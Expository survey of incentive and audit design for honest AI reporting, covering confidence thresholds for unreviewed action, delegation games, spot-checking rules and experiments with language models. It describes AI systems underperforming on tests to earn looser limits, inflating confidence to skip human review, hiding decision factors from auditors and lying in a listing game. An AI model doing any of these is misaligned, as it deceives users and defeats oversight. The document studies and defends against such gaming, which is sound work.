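If bias rises with capability, with b = 0.4c − 0.1, the ideal caps are 0.78 for the weaker AI and 0.70 for the stronger one, so the stronger one would underperform on the test to get the looser cap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can then do no better than to ignore the test and set one cap for all AIs. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, that cap is about 0.75.

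So whether testing helps depends on whether bias rises or falls with capability, and the designer has to know this beforehand. The example also leaves out two equally capable AIs with different aims, which would get the same score.

### When confidence buys autonomy

An AI may also have a stake in its report because a confident one lets it act without supervision. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that chooses an action, privately knows its probability p of success, and reports a confidence r. A proper score rewards accuracy, but the AI also receives the task's reward if an approval rule based on r lets it go ahead.

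Suppose the website publishes a listing without human review if the AI reports at least 90% confidence that the listing is accurate. The AI loses the squared difference between its reported and true confidence, and gains 0.04 if it avoids review. If its true confidence is p, it loses (0.9 − p)² by reporting 0.9, which is less than 0.04 whenever p is above 0.7. The AI therefore reports 90% whenever its true confidence is between 70% and 90%.

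The trilemma is that no AI can always choose the most helpful action, always report its true confidence and always win approval, though it can do any two of these. This follows almost immediately from the model if we assume that, in some tasks, the best action's chance of success is below the approval threshold. In those tasks, an honest report of that chance will not win approval. The finding about incentives is more informative because it gives the size of the distortion.

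The result also depends on a strict definition of calibration, under which each report must equal the true probability for that task. The more common definition requires only that claims made with 92% confidence be right 92% of the time. Suppose the AI's true confidence is 85% for half the listings and 99% for the rest. It could report 92% for all of them, pass a standard calibration audit and avoid every review, and the website couldn't tell from the reports which listings to check.

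Inflated reports do not always lead to bad decisions. If the website wants to publish every listing above 70%, it can set the threshold at 90%, because the AI will inflate its reports on the listings between 70% and 90% enough to pass. Lovén and colleagues prove that such a threshold is optimal when it does not have to exceed 100%. If the website wants a true confidence of at least 90%, no threshold is high enough, because even at 100% the AI would claim certainty about every listing above 80%.

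If a website published each listing with probability equal to the AI's report r, the AI would raise almost every report by 0.02, which the website could subtract. But the website would also publish about half the listings on which the AI is only 50% confident.

Detecting the inflation from outcomes takes a lot of data, because the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation. By the paper's bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect a ten-point inflation with error rates of 5%.

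Lovén and colleagues propose handing the uncertain tasks to a trusted delegate, or having a separate critic report the confidence. The critic's reward depends only on accuracy, so inflating the confidence would not benefit it, but it needs as much information as the acting AI has. Both remedies give up some autonomy. The researchers also ran an experiment, in 540 configurations, that generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. All five of their predictions held, with effect sizes from 1.10 to 5.35, though they warn that the method behind the largest figures overstates them. The experiment tested selection among answers rather than training.

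The designer in this model may choose only a proper score and an approval rule. If the designer knew the stake and could also deduct 0.04 for each unreviewed listing, honesty would be optimal again. If the stake varied and only the AI knew it, the AI would have two private facts, its confidence and its stake, and the designer would face the harder problem described above. Lovén and colleagues restrict the AI to one private number and leave open the case of several.

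### When the user doubts both honesty and ability

Many users can't score an AI and can only stop using it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a user who can do each task herself or pay the AI a fixed fee to try it. The AI may be honest or strategic, and its ability may be high or low. A high-ability AI more often gets tasks it is likely to complete. The AI sees whether the current task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user sees how well the AI does only on tasks she delegates.

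A single report can make the user more confident that the AI is honest but less confident in its ability. For example, if every strategic AI always reports high confidence, a report of low confidence must come from an honest AI, but it also suggests that the AI is less able.

In the two-period game, honest reporting is not an equilibrium when the report affects the AI's payoff. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck. A strategic AI could therefore claim high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

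How much the AI bluffs depends on its reputation and its patience. If its reputation would survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would cost it the next fee, it weighs the current fee against the next one. Suppose it succeeds on 20% of hard tasks, so a bluff fails 80% of the time. It then bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee at more than 80% of the next one, and on only some of them if it is more patient than that. These results assume the user delegates only after a high report.

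An AI can also hide an easy task, but only if the user treats a low report as no worse a sign than a high one. That requires her to believe that fewer than half of AIs are honest.

Arghal and colleagues then put one language model in the AI's place and told it its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from poor self-knowledge. The model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Where the theory predicts that it should always bluff, it did so 72% of the time. It expected the user to delegate after only 68% of its high reports, though she always would have. It therefore seems to have bluffed less than predicted partly because it underestimated her trust.

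On real maths questions, the model had to judge its own chances of being right. It was overconfident by 9.6 percentage points when asked directly and by 19.2 inside the game. Accuracy on answers to which it gave at least 90% confidence fell from 87% to 74%.

The researchers calculated from the first experiment's reports that a user who takes them at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest AI. Even if she knows exactly how the AI misreports, 71% of that loss remains, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. These figures come from one model playing against a simulated user who reasons perfectly, so they may not apply to real users.

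The AI bluffs because the user pays for delegation and has no other way to reward or punish it. Paying only for success would not be enough, since a bluff on a hard task would still earn a fifth of the fee on average. Suppose instead that she could pay $10 for a success and charge $10 for a failure, and that easy tasks succeed 90% of the time. The AI would expect to gain $8 from an easy task and lose $6 on a hard one, so it would report both honestly.

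### Payments that wait for the facts

An earlier paper, *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024), develops this idea for several parties at once. Each party has a private preference about a decision and private evidence about a fact that matters to everyone. The aim is an efficient decision, one that maximises the parties' total expected payoff given all their evidence.

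Suppose a website has to publish a valuation x for a car whose true market value is ω. The ideal valuation is ω for the buyer's AI and ω plus $2,000 for the dealer's AI. Each AI's loss is the square of the difference between x and its ideal. The efficient valuation is $1,000 above the best estimate of ω. The dealer's AI can push the valuation up by exaggerating its preference or its evidence.

If payments depend only on the reports, no payment rule can stop the dealer's AI from both exaggerating its evidence and misreporting its preference. To prevent exaggeration, the charge must rise with the reported value at a rate equal to the difference between the two parties' preferences. To prevent the AI from misreporting its preference, the charge must vary with the reported preference in the same way whatever the evidence. These requirements conflict, and Bergemann and colleagues use the conflict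 to prove that payments based only on reports can fail even in favourable cases.

The solution is for the website to choose the valuation first and set the payments once ω is known. It pays each party an amount equal to the other party's payoff, calculated from the other's reported preference and the actual ω. Suppose the evidence indicates a value of 10, which turns out to be right. If the dealer's AI reports honestly, the valuation is 11, each side loses 1, and the AI's total after the payment is −2. If it exaggerates its evidence by 1, the valuation is 12, which is its ideal. It then loses nothing itself, but the buyer's side loses 4, so its total is −4. Because its total equals the joint payoff, the AI does best under the efficient decision and has no reason to misreport its evidence or its preference.

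The website can also subtract what the buyer's side would have received without the dealer's AI. Suppose the buyer's AI alone would have estimated the value at 8. The dealer's AI then receives 4 for improving the estimate and pays 1 for pulling the valuation towards its own preference.

If the website eventually observes ω and the other parties are honest, each party does best by reporting honestly. The same is true if the website has only a noisy but unbiased estimate of ω and everyone's payoff is linear in ω. If the estimate becomes accurate as data accumulate, and some smoothness conditions hold, the most a party could gain by lying shrinks towards zero. The estimate can't simply be built from the same reports, because the parties could then change their payments by misreporting. The method also fails if one party's preference directly affects another's payoff, because a party could then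 change its payment without changing the decision.

The decision may also determine what the website can observe. Suppose two dealers compete for one advertising slot. A click is worth $2 to dealer A and $1 to dealer B, and viewers click A's advert 10% of the time and B's 50%. B should win, because its advert is worth 50 cents per display and A's only 20. If the winner pays the other dealer's value per click, A can win by claiming a much higher click rate. It then pays $1 for each click and makes an average profit of 10 cents per display. The right charge would be 50 cents per display, but while A's advert is in the slot, the website can't observe how often viewers would have clicked B's. It needs an estimate from elsewhere, such as B's results in other auctions. The website never gets such an estimate for the car's comfort, so it has nothing on which to base a later payment.

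## Checking only some of the attributes

A website could establish most facts about a car by paying for enough inspections, but it can usually afford only one or two per listing. If every attribute has a fixed chance of being checked, separable scores still work, because that chance acts as one more positive weight.

An inspector can fix the odds of checking each attribute in advance or decide what to check after reading the report. Deciding afterward lets the inspector focus on the claims that matter most, but it also gives the AI some control over the inspection. In one model from economics, deciding afterward makes the whole report truthful when fixed odds would not. In a newer model of AI systems that explain their own decisions, it gives the AI a reason to hide things, and fixed odds solve the problem. Both models assume that the AI knows the checking rule and that every attribute can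 be checked.

### One inspection, with odds set by the report

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, study a receiver who can check only one attribute. She announces in advance how likely she is to check each attribute after each possible report. She cannot fine or reward the sender, whose payoff depends only on what she ends up believing.

Suppose a car's engine adds t₁ to what a buyer will pay and its gearbox adds t₂. The AI knows both values, reports r₁ and r₂, and earns whatever the buyer pays. An inspector can test one part and measure its value exactly. He tests the engine with probability r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and the gearbox with probability r₂/(r₁ + r₂), so he is more likely to test the part with the larger reported value. If the test matches the report, the buyer believes the whole report and pays r₁ + r₂. If not, she assumes the other part is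 worthless and pays only the measured value of the tested part.

An honest AI gets t₁ + t₂ whichever part the inspector tests. Now suppose it reports the engine honestly but lies about the gearbox. An engine test finds nothing wrong, and the buyer pays r₁ + r₂. A gearbox test exposes the lie, and she pays t₂. Because r₁ = t₁, the AI's expected payoff is

[r₁/(r₁ + r₂)] × (r₁ + r₂) + [r₂/(r₁ + r₂)] × t₂
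= t₁ + t₂ × r₂/(r₁ + r₂),

which is never more than t₁ + t₂. If the AI lies about both parts, either test exposes it, and it gets t₁ or t₂ instead of their sum. So no lie pays.

For example, suppose the engine is worth $600 and the gearbox $200. An honest AI earns $800. If the AI instead claims $600 for the gearbox, the inspector tests each part half the time. The AI gets $1,200 when the inspector tests the engine and $200 when the inspector tests the gearbox, an average of $700. A bigger lie loses less money. Claiming $1,800 for the gearbox earns an average of $750, which approaches $800 as the claim grows. If the gearbox is actually worthless, lying about it costs the AI nothing. The rule removes any gain from lying, but an AI with even a small outside reason to lie might still do so.

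This treatment of a caught liar comes from Carroll and Egorov (2017), a working paper with the same title as the published version. In the published version's main model, the buyer instead treats a caught liar's whole car as worthless. Every lie about the gearbox alone then earns exactly $600 on average, whatever its size.

These are the only odds that work. Suppose the report is ($600, $200). A car with a $600 engine and a worthless gearbox could be reported the same way, and would earn $800 whenever the inspector tested the engine. To keep its average down to the $600 it would earn if reported honestly, the inspector must test the gearbox at least 25% of the time. By the same argument, he must test the engine at least 75% of the time because the car could instead have a worthless engine and a $200 gearbox. These minimums add up to 100%, so he must test the engine exactly 75% of the time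 and the gearbox exactly 25%.

In particular, tossing a coin to decide which attribute to check does not prevent lying. The seller of the car with the worthless engine could report ($600, $200) and get $800 half the time, an average of $400 instead of the $200 from an honest report. In this model, making the odds of checking each attribute follow the report removes the profitable lie that fixed odds leave.

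To use the rule, the buyer needs to know how her payments depend on her beliefs, but not how common good engines are. The rule also extends to any number of attributes, with each one checked in proportion to what it adds to the total.

### Substitutes and complements

The example assumes that the two values are added together. Carroll and Egorov show that the receiver can also learn everything when the payoff is *submodular*, meaning that an improvement in one attribute adds the same or less when the others are better. If the payoff is strictly *supermodular*, meaning that an improvement adds more when the others are better, no checking rule lets her learn everything.

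A buyer who wants the car for spare parts and has room for only one part will pay for the more valuable one. The parts are substitutes for her, so the inspector can test whichever part the AI rates higher. A buyer who wants to drive the car needs both parts to work, so suppose she pays nothing unless they do. Honestly reporting a good engine and a dead gearbox then earns nothing, so any chance of escaping detection makes it worthwhile to claim that both parts work. To deter this lie, the inspector would have to test the gearbox every time. To deter the same lie about a dead engine, he would have to test the engine every time, and he can't do both.

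For two attributes, when the buyer can treat a caught liar's car as worthless, the exact condition is that the car is never worth more than the sum of what each part would be worth if the other were worthless. A bonus for reaching a target breaks this condition. If the dealer gets a bonus only when the parts are worth at least $800 together, a $600 engine and a $200 gearbox earn it jointly, but neither does alone. The dealer's payoff is then not a plain sum over the parts, even though the total value still is. Payoffs that flatten out as the total rises don't cause this problem. A checking rule that works for an AI that cares about average earnings also works for one that dislikes risk, because honesty brings a guaranteed payoff and lying is a gamble.

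Whether the receiver can learn everything can also depend on how a caught liar is treated. Carroll and Egorov give an example in the working paper that fits the car. Suppose two good parts sell for $1,200, a good one and a fair one for $900, and a fair one and a worthless one for $700. A dealer with one good part and one fair part claims that both are good, and the inspector tests each part half the time. If a caught liar gets nothing, the dealer earns $600 on average by lying, less than the $900 he would get by being honest. If the buyer instead believes the test and pays $700, the dealer averages $950 by lying and does better than by being honest. Changing the odds doesn't help, because the inspector will still test at least one of the parts no more than half the time. When the payoff is submodular, the receiver can learn everything under either treatment.

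### When the inspection is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the inspector measures each part exactly. If he is slightly off and values an engine at $599 when the AI correctly reported $600, this rule would treat an honest AI as a liar. Carroll and Egorov describe a version that avoids this problem by having the AI report only each part's share of the total.

In the example, the AI says that the engine makes up 75% of the value, and the inspector tests the engine with a probability of 75%. If he finds that it is worth $600, the buyer infers that the gearbox is worth $200. If the AI claims a share of 50% instead, the buyer infers a total of $1,200 from an engine test and $400 from a gearbox test, an average of $800. Any claimed share between 0 and 100% gives the same average, so the AI cannot gain by lying, but it cannot lose either unless it dislikes risk. A small error in the measurement,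 or in what the AI knows, now causes only a small error in the buyer's estimate. The inspector also has a reason to do the test, since the buyer needs it to learn the total. Under the original rule, the buyer already believes the report before the test and might skip the test to save the fee.

Carroll and Egorov find that when tests are noisy, the buyer can no longer learn everything, but her beliefs approach the truth as the noise shrinks. They prove this for one family of probability distributions. In that case, the odds of testing each part also depend on what the buyer knew beforehand. The inspector tests a part more often if its value was more uncertain, because a false report about it would change the buyer's mind more.

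### Scoring an AI's account of its own decision

Noise matters more in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the attributes are the factors behind an AI's own answer. Suppose an AI advises against buying a car and reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the mileage, a past collision and the service history each influenced its advice. A tester can check the reported influence of the mileage by replacing the mileage with other plausible figures and running the AI again. If half of the replacements change the advice, the mileage has an influence of 0.5.

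The influence Δⱼ of factor j is the probability that the answer changes when the tester replaces that factor with a random alternative and changes nothing else. A truthful report p equals the vector of all m influences, (Δ₁, …, Δₘ).

This definition has a drawback when factors overlap. If either the mileage or the collision would have been enough on its own for the AI to advise against the car, changing just one of them leaves the advice the same. Both then have an influence of zero, and a report counts as truthful if it says that neither mattered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that replacing one factor at a time misses interactions like this. Testing every combination would catch them, but the number of combinations doubles with each added factor.

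The tester makes n replacements for each factor and records D̂ⱼ, the fraction that change the answer. The *Counterfactual Brier Score* (CBS) is

−Σ (pⱼ − D̂ⱼ)².

It is an ordinary separable Brier score that uses the tester's estimates as the outcomes. The estimate is right on average, but it varies from one set of replacements to the next, and the expected penalty for a checked factor is

(pⱼ − Δⱼ)² + cⱼ, where cⱼ = Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/n.

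The first part penalizes misreporting. The second, cⱼ, penalizes noise in the estimate and applies even to an honest AI. For example, with an influence of 0.5 and three replacements, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an honest report of 0.5 never matches it and loses 0.083 on average.

If the tester checks each factor with a fixed probability, the noise doesn't change which report is best for the AI. The noise adds the same penalty whatever the AI reports, so the AI does best by making the rest of the penalty zero.

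### Why proportional checks reward silence

Suppose the tester can check only one factor per answer and chooses it with probability proportional to its reported influence. If the three factors each have an influence of 0.5, an honest report leads to one check and an expected penalty of 0.083. Zhang and colleagues assume that no check takes place if the AI reports zero for every factor. The penalty is then zero, so the AI does best by claiming that nothing influenced it.

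In this example, the AI gains only because we assume the tester doesn't check an all-zero report. A tester could remove this gain by checking a random factor whenever the AI reports all zeros. Hiding only one or two of the three factors gains the AI nothing, because the tester still makes one check and the noise is the same for each factor.

That repair fails when some factors are noisier than others. Suppose the mileage has an influence of 1, and the collision and the service history have 0.5 each. A factor with an influence of 1 always changes the answer, so it has no noise. If the AI reports all three factors honestly, half the checks go to the two noisy ones and the expected penalty is 0.042. If it reports the mileage honestly and hides the other two, every check goes to the mileage and the penalty is zero.

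If a designer tries to fix this by giving the AI a bonus B for each factor that it reports and the tester checks, the AI can gain by reporting factors that had no influence. When the tester checks such a factor, a report of pⱼ has a penalty of pⱼ², so the bonus exceeds the penalty for any report between 0 and √B. With a bonus of 0.25, claiming an influence of 0.3 for the car's colour gains the AI 0.16 each time the tester checks it.

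### A minimum chance for every factor

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is a report-independent floor. The tester sets aside a fraction α of the checking budget and spreads it evenly over all the factors, whatever the AI reports. The rest follows the reported influences. With a budget of k checks, factor j gets on average

αk/m + (1 − α)k × pⱼ/Σpₗ

checks. An AI that reports zero can no longer avoid checks altogether, and if the tester checks a factor it has hidden, it pays for the misreport as well as for the noise. The total number of checks stays the same.

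They prove that honesty beats hiding everything when α exceeds

α* = 1/(1 + B), with B = (ΣΔⱼ × ΣΔⱼ²)/(m × ΣΔⱼcⱼ).

(This B is not the bonus.) For three factors with an influence of 0.5 and a budget of one check, the threshold can be worked out directly. An honest AI always faces one check and expects to lose c = 0.25/n. An AI that hides everything faces a check with probability α and then expects to lose 0.25 + c. Honesty is better when

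α(0.25 + c) > c, or α > 1/(n + 1).

With three replacements per factor, the floor must exceed 25%, and with ten it must exceed about 9%. Zhang and colleagues recommend 10%, but at three replacements that is too low for this example, because hiding everything would have an expected penalty of 0.033, compared with 0.083 for honesty. Their 10% worked on their data but does not follow from the theory.

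The threshold also depends heavily on how strong the influences are. If all factors have the same influence, the formula gives:

| Influence of each factor | Floor needed with 3 replacements | Floor needed with 10 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 1% |

A small floor is enough for decisive factors but not for weak ones, because hiding a weak factor leaves little evidence and the noise in checking it is comparatively large.

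The threshold is based on comparing honesty only with hiding everything, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and hiding just one factor can still lower the expected penalty. Take two factors with influences of 1 and 0.5, three replacements and one check. The formula gives a threshold of about 4%, but with a floor of 10%, the expected penalty is 0.029 for an honest report and 0.017 for one that hides only the second factor. Honesty has the lower penalty of the two only when the floor exceeds 18%. Even then, the AI does slightly better by shading its report. With a floor of 25%, it would report the second factor as about 0.46, because a lower figure makes the check more likely to fall on the factor without noise. Exact honesty is the best choice in every case only under a rule that does not depend on the report at all.

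The floor has to include factors that the AI never mentions, so the tester needs to list the factors in advance. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses such a list for AI agents that must support their proposed actions with claims. A validator audits each proposal with a set probability, and in each audit it checks a few types of claim drawn at random from a fixed list. If it audits half of the proposals and draws two types out of ten, each type has a 10% chance of being checked. The rules also penalize proposals that contain nothing to audit.

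### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested five models, three from Alibaba's Qwen series and two from DeepSeek, on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. GSM8K contains maths word problems, and its factors are the numbers in each problem. HotpotQA asks questions about ten paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. BBQ tests for social bias, and StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that depend on several facts. The researchers replaced each factor three times, which took about 70,000 extra queries.

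They first asked the models for honest reports, without any checking rule. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.965 on GSM8K, 0.783 on HotpotQA, 0.709 on BBQ and 0.458 on StrategyQA. So a model can misreport its influences without any incentive to do so. On one HotpotQA question, a model named only one of the ten paragraphs as important, although changing any of them changed its answer. The researchers attributed this to the model being mistaken about itself. In the terms used earlier, CBS measures whether the report is truthful, not whether it is honest. The theory assumes that the AI knows its own influences.

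In another case, from BBQ, a model read that Helen had failed the maths part of an interview and John had done well. It answered that John was good at maths and reported that the candidates' identities had no influence on its answer. When the testers changed the identities, the answer changed. This doesn't necessarily show bias, since swapping the two people could also change which answer is right. But with purely proportional checks, the testers would never have examined the candidates' identities.

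The researchers then used the measured influences to simulate an AI that always chooses the report with the best expected score. Across 4,000 problem-and-model pairs, the results were:

| Checking rule | Factors reported truthfully | Factors hidden | Factors inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the report | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

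With a 10% floor, the simulated AI reported about 98% of factors truthfully. Under proportional checks, it reported 63.1% truthfully. It inflated exactly the same share once there was a bonus, which encourages an AI to inflate factors that had no influence. The simplest explanation is that 63.1% of the factors had no influence, so zero was the true report for them, and that the AI hid practically every factor that did matter.

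The 10% floor may also have worked partly because of the data. In all four cases that the paper describes in detail, every measured influence is exactly 0 or 1. Such factors have no noise penalty in the simulation, so by the formula any floor above zero is enough. Tasks with influences nearer the middle of that range would probably need a higher floor.

The pattern also held with other scoring rules. On a sample of 600 problems, the simulated AI hid 39.7% of factors under proportional checks with either the Brier or the logarithmic score, and 26.1% with the spherical score. With a 10% floor, it reported 98.4% of factors truthfully under all three scores. The results did depend on how the researchers divided a problem into factors. On BBQ, merging five factors into two raised the share hidden under proportional checks from 43.4% to 80.1%, though the AI still reported every factor truthfully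 with the floor.

Real models responded to the incentive mainly when they were shown the expected reward for each option. The researchers described the checking rule and offered a menu of reports, including a truthful one and one that hid everything. When the menu listed expected rewards, the models nearly always hid everything under proportional checks and told the truth under fixed odds. However, the prompt told them to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so this mostly tested whether they could find the largest number in a list. When they had to work out the best option from the rule alone, they chose the truthful report much less often.

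The models also played a repeated game in which they saw their score after each round. Proportional checks led to more hiding and lower accuracy than fixed odds, and the difference was clearest for the two strongest models over 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues treat this only as evidence of the effect's direction. The effect matters more for training than for a single conversation, because a model trained on such a score would get the same feedback many thousands of times and would not need to understand the rule.

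### Why the same kind of rule works in one model and fails in another

Checks proportional to the report make the used-car listing truthful but not the explanation, because only in the explanation model does a check lower an honest AI's payoff. The inspector measures the engine exactly, so an honest AI gets $800 whichever part he tests and has no reason to influence his choice. In the explanation model, an honest AI loses 0.083 on average each time the tester checks a factor with an influence of 0.5, and loses nothing on an unchecked factor. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid checks even when it has nothing to hide, and under proportional checks it can do so by reporting less.

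An honest reporter may also want to be checked. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, study students who grade each other's work as, say, good or bad. A teaching assistant regrades some of it, and students earn a reward only if the assistant checks their grade and agrees with it. In one of their examples, 80% of the work is good, so a lazy student would write "good" without reading it. Graders who read the work are right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading.

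If the assistant checks every student with the same probability, that probability has to be 50% to make reading worthwhile. The assistant can regrade less by checking a report of "good" about 10% of the time and a report of "bad" about 29% of the time. The rarer grade then has a better chance of a reward, which cancels the advantage of always guessing the common one. With three students per assignment, the assistant has to regrade 18% of the work instead of 50%, and with ten, 23%. To reach these figures, it must sometimes ignore a regrade that is already available, because using it for every student would undo the difference in odds.

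Choosing what to check based on the report also helps when only liars are penalized. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study many people who each make a single claim. Suppose a website pays sellers $200 for a standard car and $600 for a premium one, and fines them $1,000 if an inspection exposes a false claim. The owner of a standard car gains $400 by calling it premium, so checking slightly more than 40% of premium claims deters the lie. Nobody gains by calling a premium car standard, so those claims need no checks. Under assumptions that include no single seller being able to shift the week's overall mix of claims, the website gains nothing by also adjusting the odds of a check to that mix.

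This suggests another remedy for the explanation model, which is to add back the noise penalty. The tester can use the same replacements to estimate the penalty as D̂ⱼ(1 − D̂ⱼ)/(n − 1), which equals cⱼ on average. If one of three replacements changes the answer, the tester adds back 0.11. An honest AI would then expect to lose nothing from a check, and any floor above zero would make the truthful report the best one, even for weak factors. The tester would still need the floor, because without it an AI that hid everything would do as well as an honest one.

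These floors are for an AI that cares only about its score. If the AI also gains from the lie, the chance of a check has to be high enough for the expected penalty to at least equal that gain. In the earlier example, where a false mileage earns the dealer $600 and the fine is $1,000, that chance must be at least 60%. With a 10% floor, the fine would have to be at least $6,000.

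## Claims that can be checked mixed with claims that cannot

The checking rules described so far are designed for cases where an inspector can check every attribute. In practice, an inspector can check a car's mileage against records but has no records of its comfort. When a listing includes both kinds of claim, a buyer can learn something from what the AI chose not to prove, but the AI can also lie only in the claims that can't be checked.

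### Why silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller may reveal a checkable fact even if no rule requires it. Suppose AIs sell cars, and every car has a service record that scores its condition between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. An AI can publish the record or leave it out of the listing, but can't alter it. If every listing left it out, buyers would assume the average score, 0.5, so an AI selling a car with a higher score would gain by publishing. The cars still listed without a record would then average 0.25, so an AI whose car scored between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by publishing.

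Unravelling requires publishing to be free. If publishing costs the AI the equivalent of 0.1 on this scale, it stays silent about cars that score below 0.2. Buyers value a car with no published score at 0.1, which is also what a published score of 0.2 is worth to the AI after the cost.

Buyers also have to know that the AI has the record. In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out that a seller may be silent because it has no evidence. Suppose the records of a quarter of all cars are lost and buyers cannot tell which. The AI then publishes only scores above one third. Half of the unreported cars have lost records and average 0.5. The AI is withholding the scores of the other half, which average one sixth. Buyers put an unreported car at the average of the two, one third, so the AI gains nothing by publishing a score of exactly one third. Buyers therefore mark down cars with lost records from 0.5 to 0.33.

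An AI can hide less when fewer records are missing. If only 1% of cars are missing their records, the cut-off falls to 0.09. A website could get much of this benefit by logging which records the AI opened and telling buyers when a listing omits one of them.

### How a lie can move from mileage to comfort

Suppose a buyer will pay the asking price of $8,000 only if the listing makes the car seem worth that much. An accurate listing makes it seem worth $7,400. Reporting 60,000 miles instead of the true 80,000 would add $600, and so would rating the comfort at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Inflating the comfort rating costs the dealer about $50 in goodwill, but nobody checks the mileage, so the AI lies about the mileage.

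The website now checks the mileage on every listing and charges a $1,000 fine for each false figure. The AI reports 80,000 miles and rates the comfort at 0.8. Every checkable claim in the listing is now true, but the buyer still overpays by $600.

In this example, the AI switches from lying about mileage to lying about comfort because it has a target to reach and needs only one lie to reach it. If the dealer earned more with every extra dollar of apparent value, the AI would have told both lies from the start, and checking the mileage would have removed one of them. Designers should therefore worry most about this shift when they reward an AI for closing a sale or passing a threshold. Seeing many verified claims in a listing may also make the buyer trust the comfort rating more.

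### When good evidence backfires

Sellers may hide good news as well as bad, although the unravelling argument implies that they hide only bad news. Vravosinos (2025) shows why in *Multidimensional screening with substitutable attributes and costly verification*. An evaluator must accept or reject a candidate who can prove her training but not her talent. The evaluator can test her, but the result depends on both. If she proves more training, a good result becomes weaker evidence of talent, so she may hide some of her training.

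An AI describing a car to a buyer can prove recent servicing with invoices, but no document proves that the engine is sound. A test drive gives a rating that is the average of the servicing and soundness scores. Suppose the rating is 0.6 and the true servicing score is 0.8, so the engine's soundness is 0.4. If the AI shows only enough invoices to support a servicing score of 0.4, and the buyer takes them at face value, she will infer a soundness of 0.8.

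Whether the AI gains by hiding invoices depends on what the buyer wants. A buyer who plans to keep the car for years might give servicing a weight of 30% and soundness 70%. She values the car at 0.52 if she sees all the invoices and at 0.68 if she sees half, so the AI hides some. If the weights are reversed, she values the car at 0.68 with all the invoices and 0.52 with half, so the AI shows everything. In general, the AI gains by hiding invoices when the test reflects the unprovable quality less than the buyer cares about it.

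The buyer can't assume that invoices are missing, because some cars have had little servicing. Vravosinos works out the best policy for an evaluator who commits to it in advance. When candidates would benefit from hiding proof, this policy never uses both the proof and the test on the same candidate. A car buyer following it accepts the cars with the most invoices without a test drive and judges the rest on the test drive alone.

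This policy makes three kinds of mistake. It accepts some bad cars without a test when they have many invoices, accepts some bad cars after a test when they have a moderate number, and rejects some good cars when they have few. The policy favours well-serviced cars even if the buyer places no value on servicing. The seller of a well-serviced car can always hide invoices to make it pass for a sounder car with the same rating, so the buyer cannot treat it any worse than the sounder car. If the test instead gives soundness more weight than the buyer does, and costs nothing, she can use both the test and the invoices and make no mistakes.

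### Language models in a mixed game

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) puts language models in this position with a game called MixTalk. One model, the sender, sees 12 or 24 attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. Tools can check half of them. The sender chooses which attributes to state, gives each a value that may be false, and adds a short persuasive note. A second model, the receiver, can make two to four checks when there are 12 attributes and three to eight when there are 24. It then estimates every attribute, including any the sender left out. Both models know each other's aims and how the attributes tend to go together.

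The sender scores on some attributes when the receiver's estimate is correct, and on others it scores more the higher the estimate is. It loses points for every attribute it states. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of its claims, it also loses its entire score for persuasion. The receiver scores for accuracy and loses points for each check, but if a check catches a lie, the receiver's estimate counts as perfect.

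The game has three settings: job applications, medical insurance claims and used-car listings. On the short used-car list, the buyer has no way to check comfort, but the long list includes a tool for measuring it. The long list also includes the risk of flood damage, which the buyer has to judge mainly from what the seller says. On the short list, a stronger engine tends to go with worse fuel economy, so a seller who proves the engine is strong lowers the buyer's estimate of fuel economy.

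Mahmud and colleagues had five models play both roles, with 90 games for each pairing at each list length. They measured fabrication and exaggeration by how far the stated values were from the truth, for checkable and uncheckable attributes respectively. Omission was the share of attributes that the sender left unstated. All three measures give more weight to the attributes that matter more to the sender. With 12 attributes, the results were:

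| Model | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
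| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Three of the four models that lied did so more on uncheckable attributes, as the mileage example would suggest. Lying earned them little. GPT-4.1-mini never misstated anything and earned 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the best sender. The prompt told senders to be persuasive and to maximise their payoff, so these figures do not show how often models lie without such instructions.

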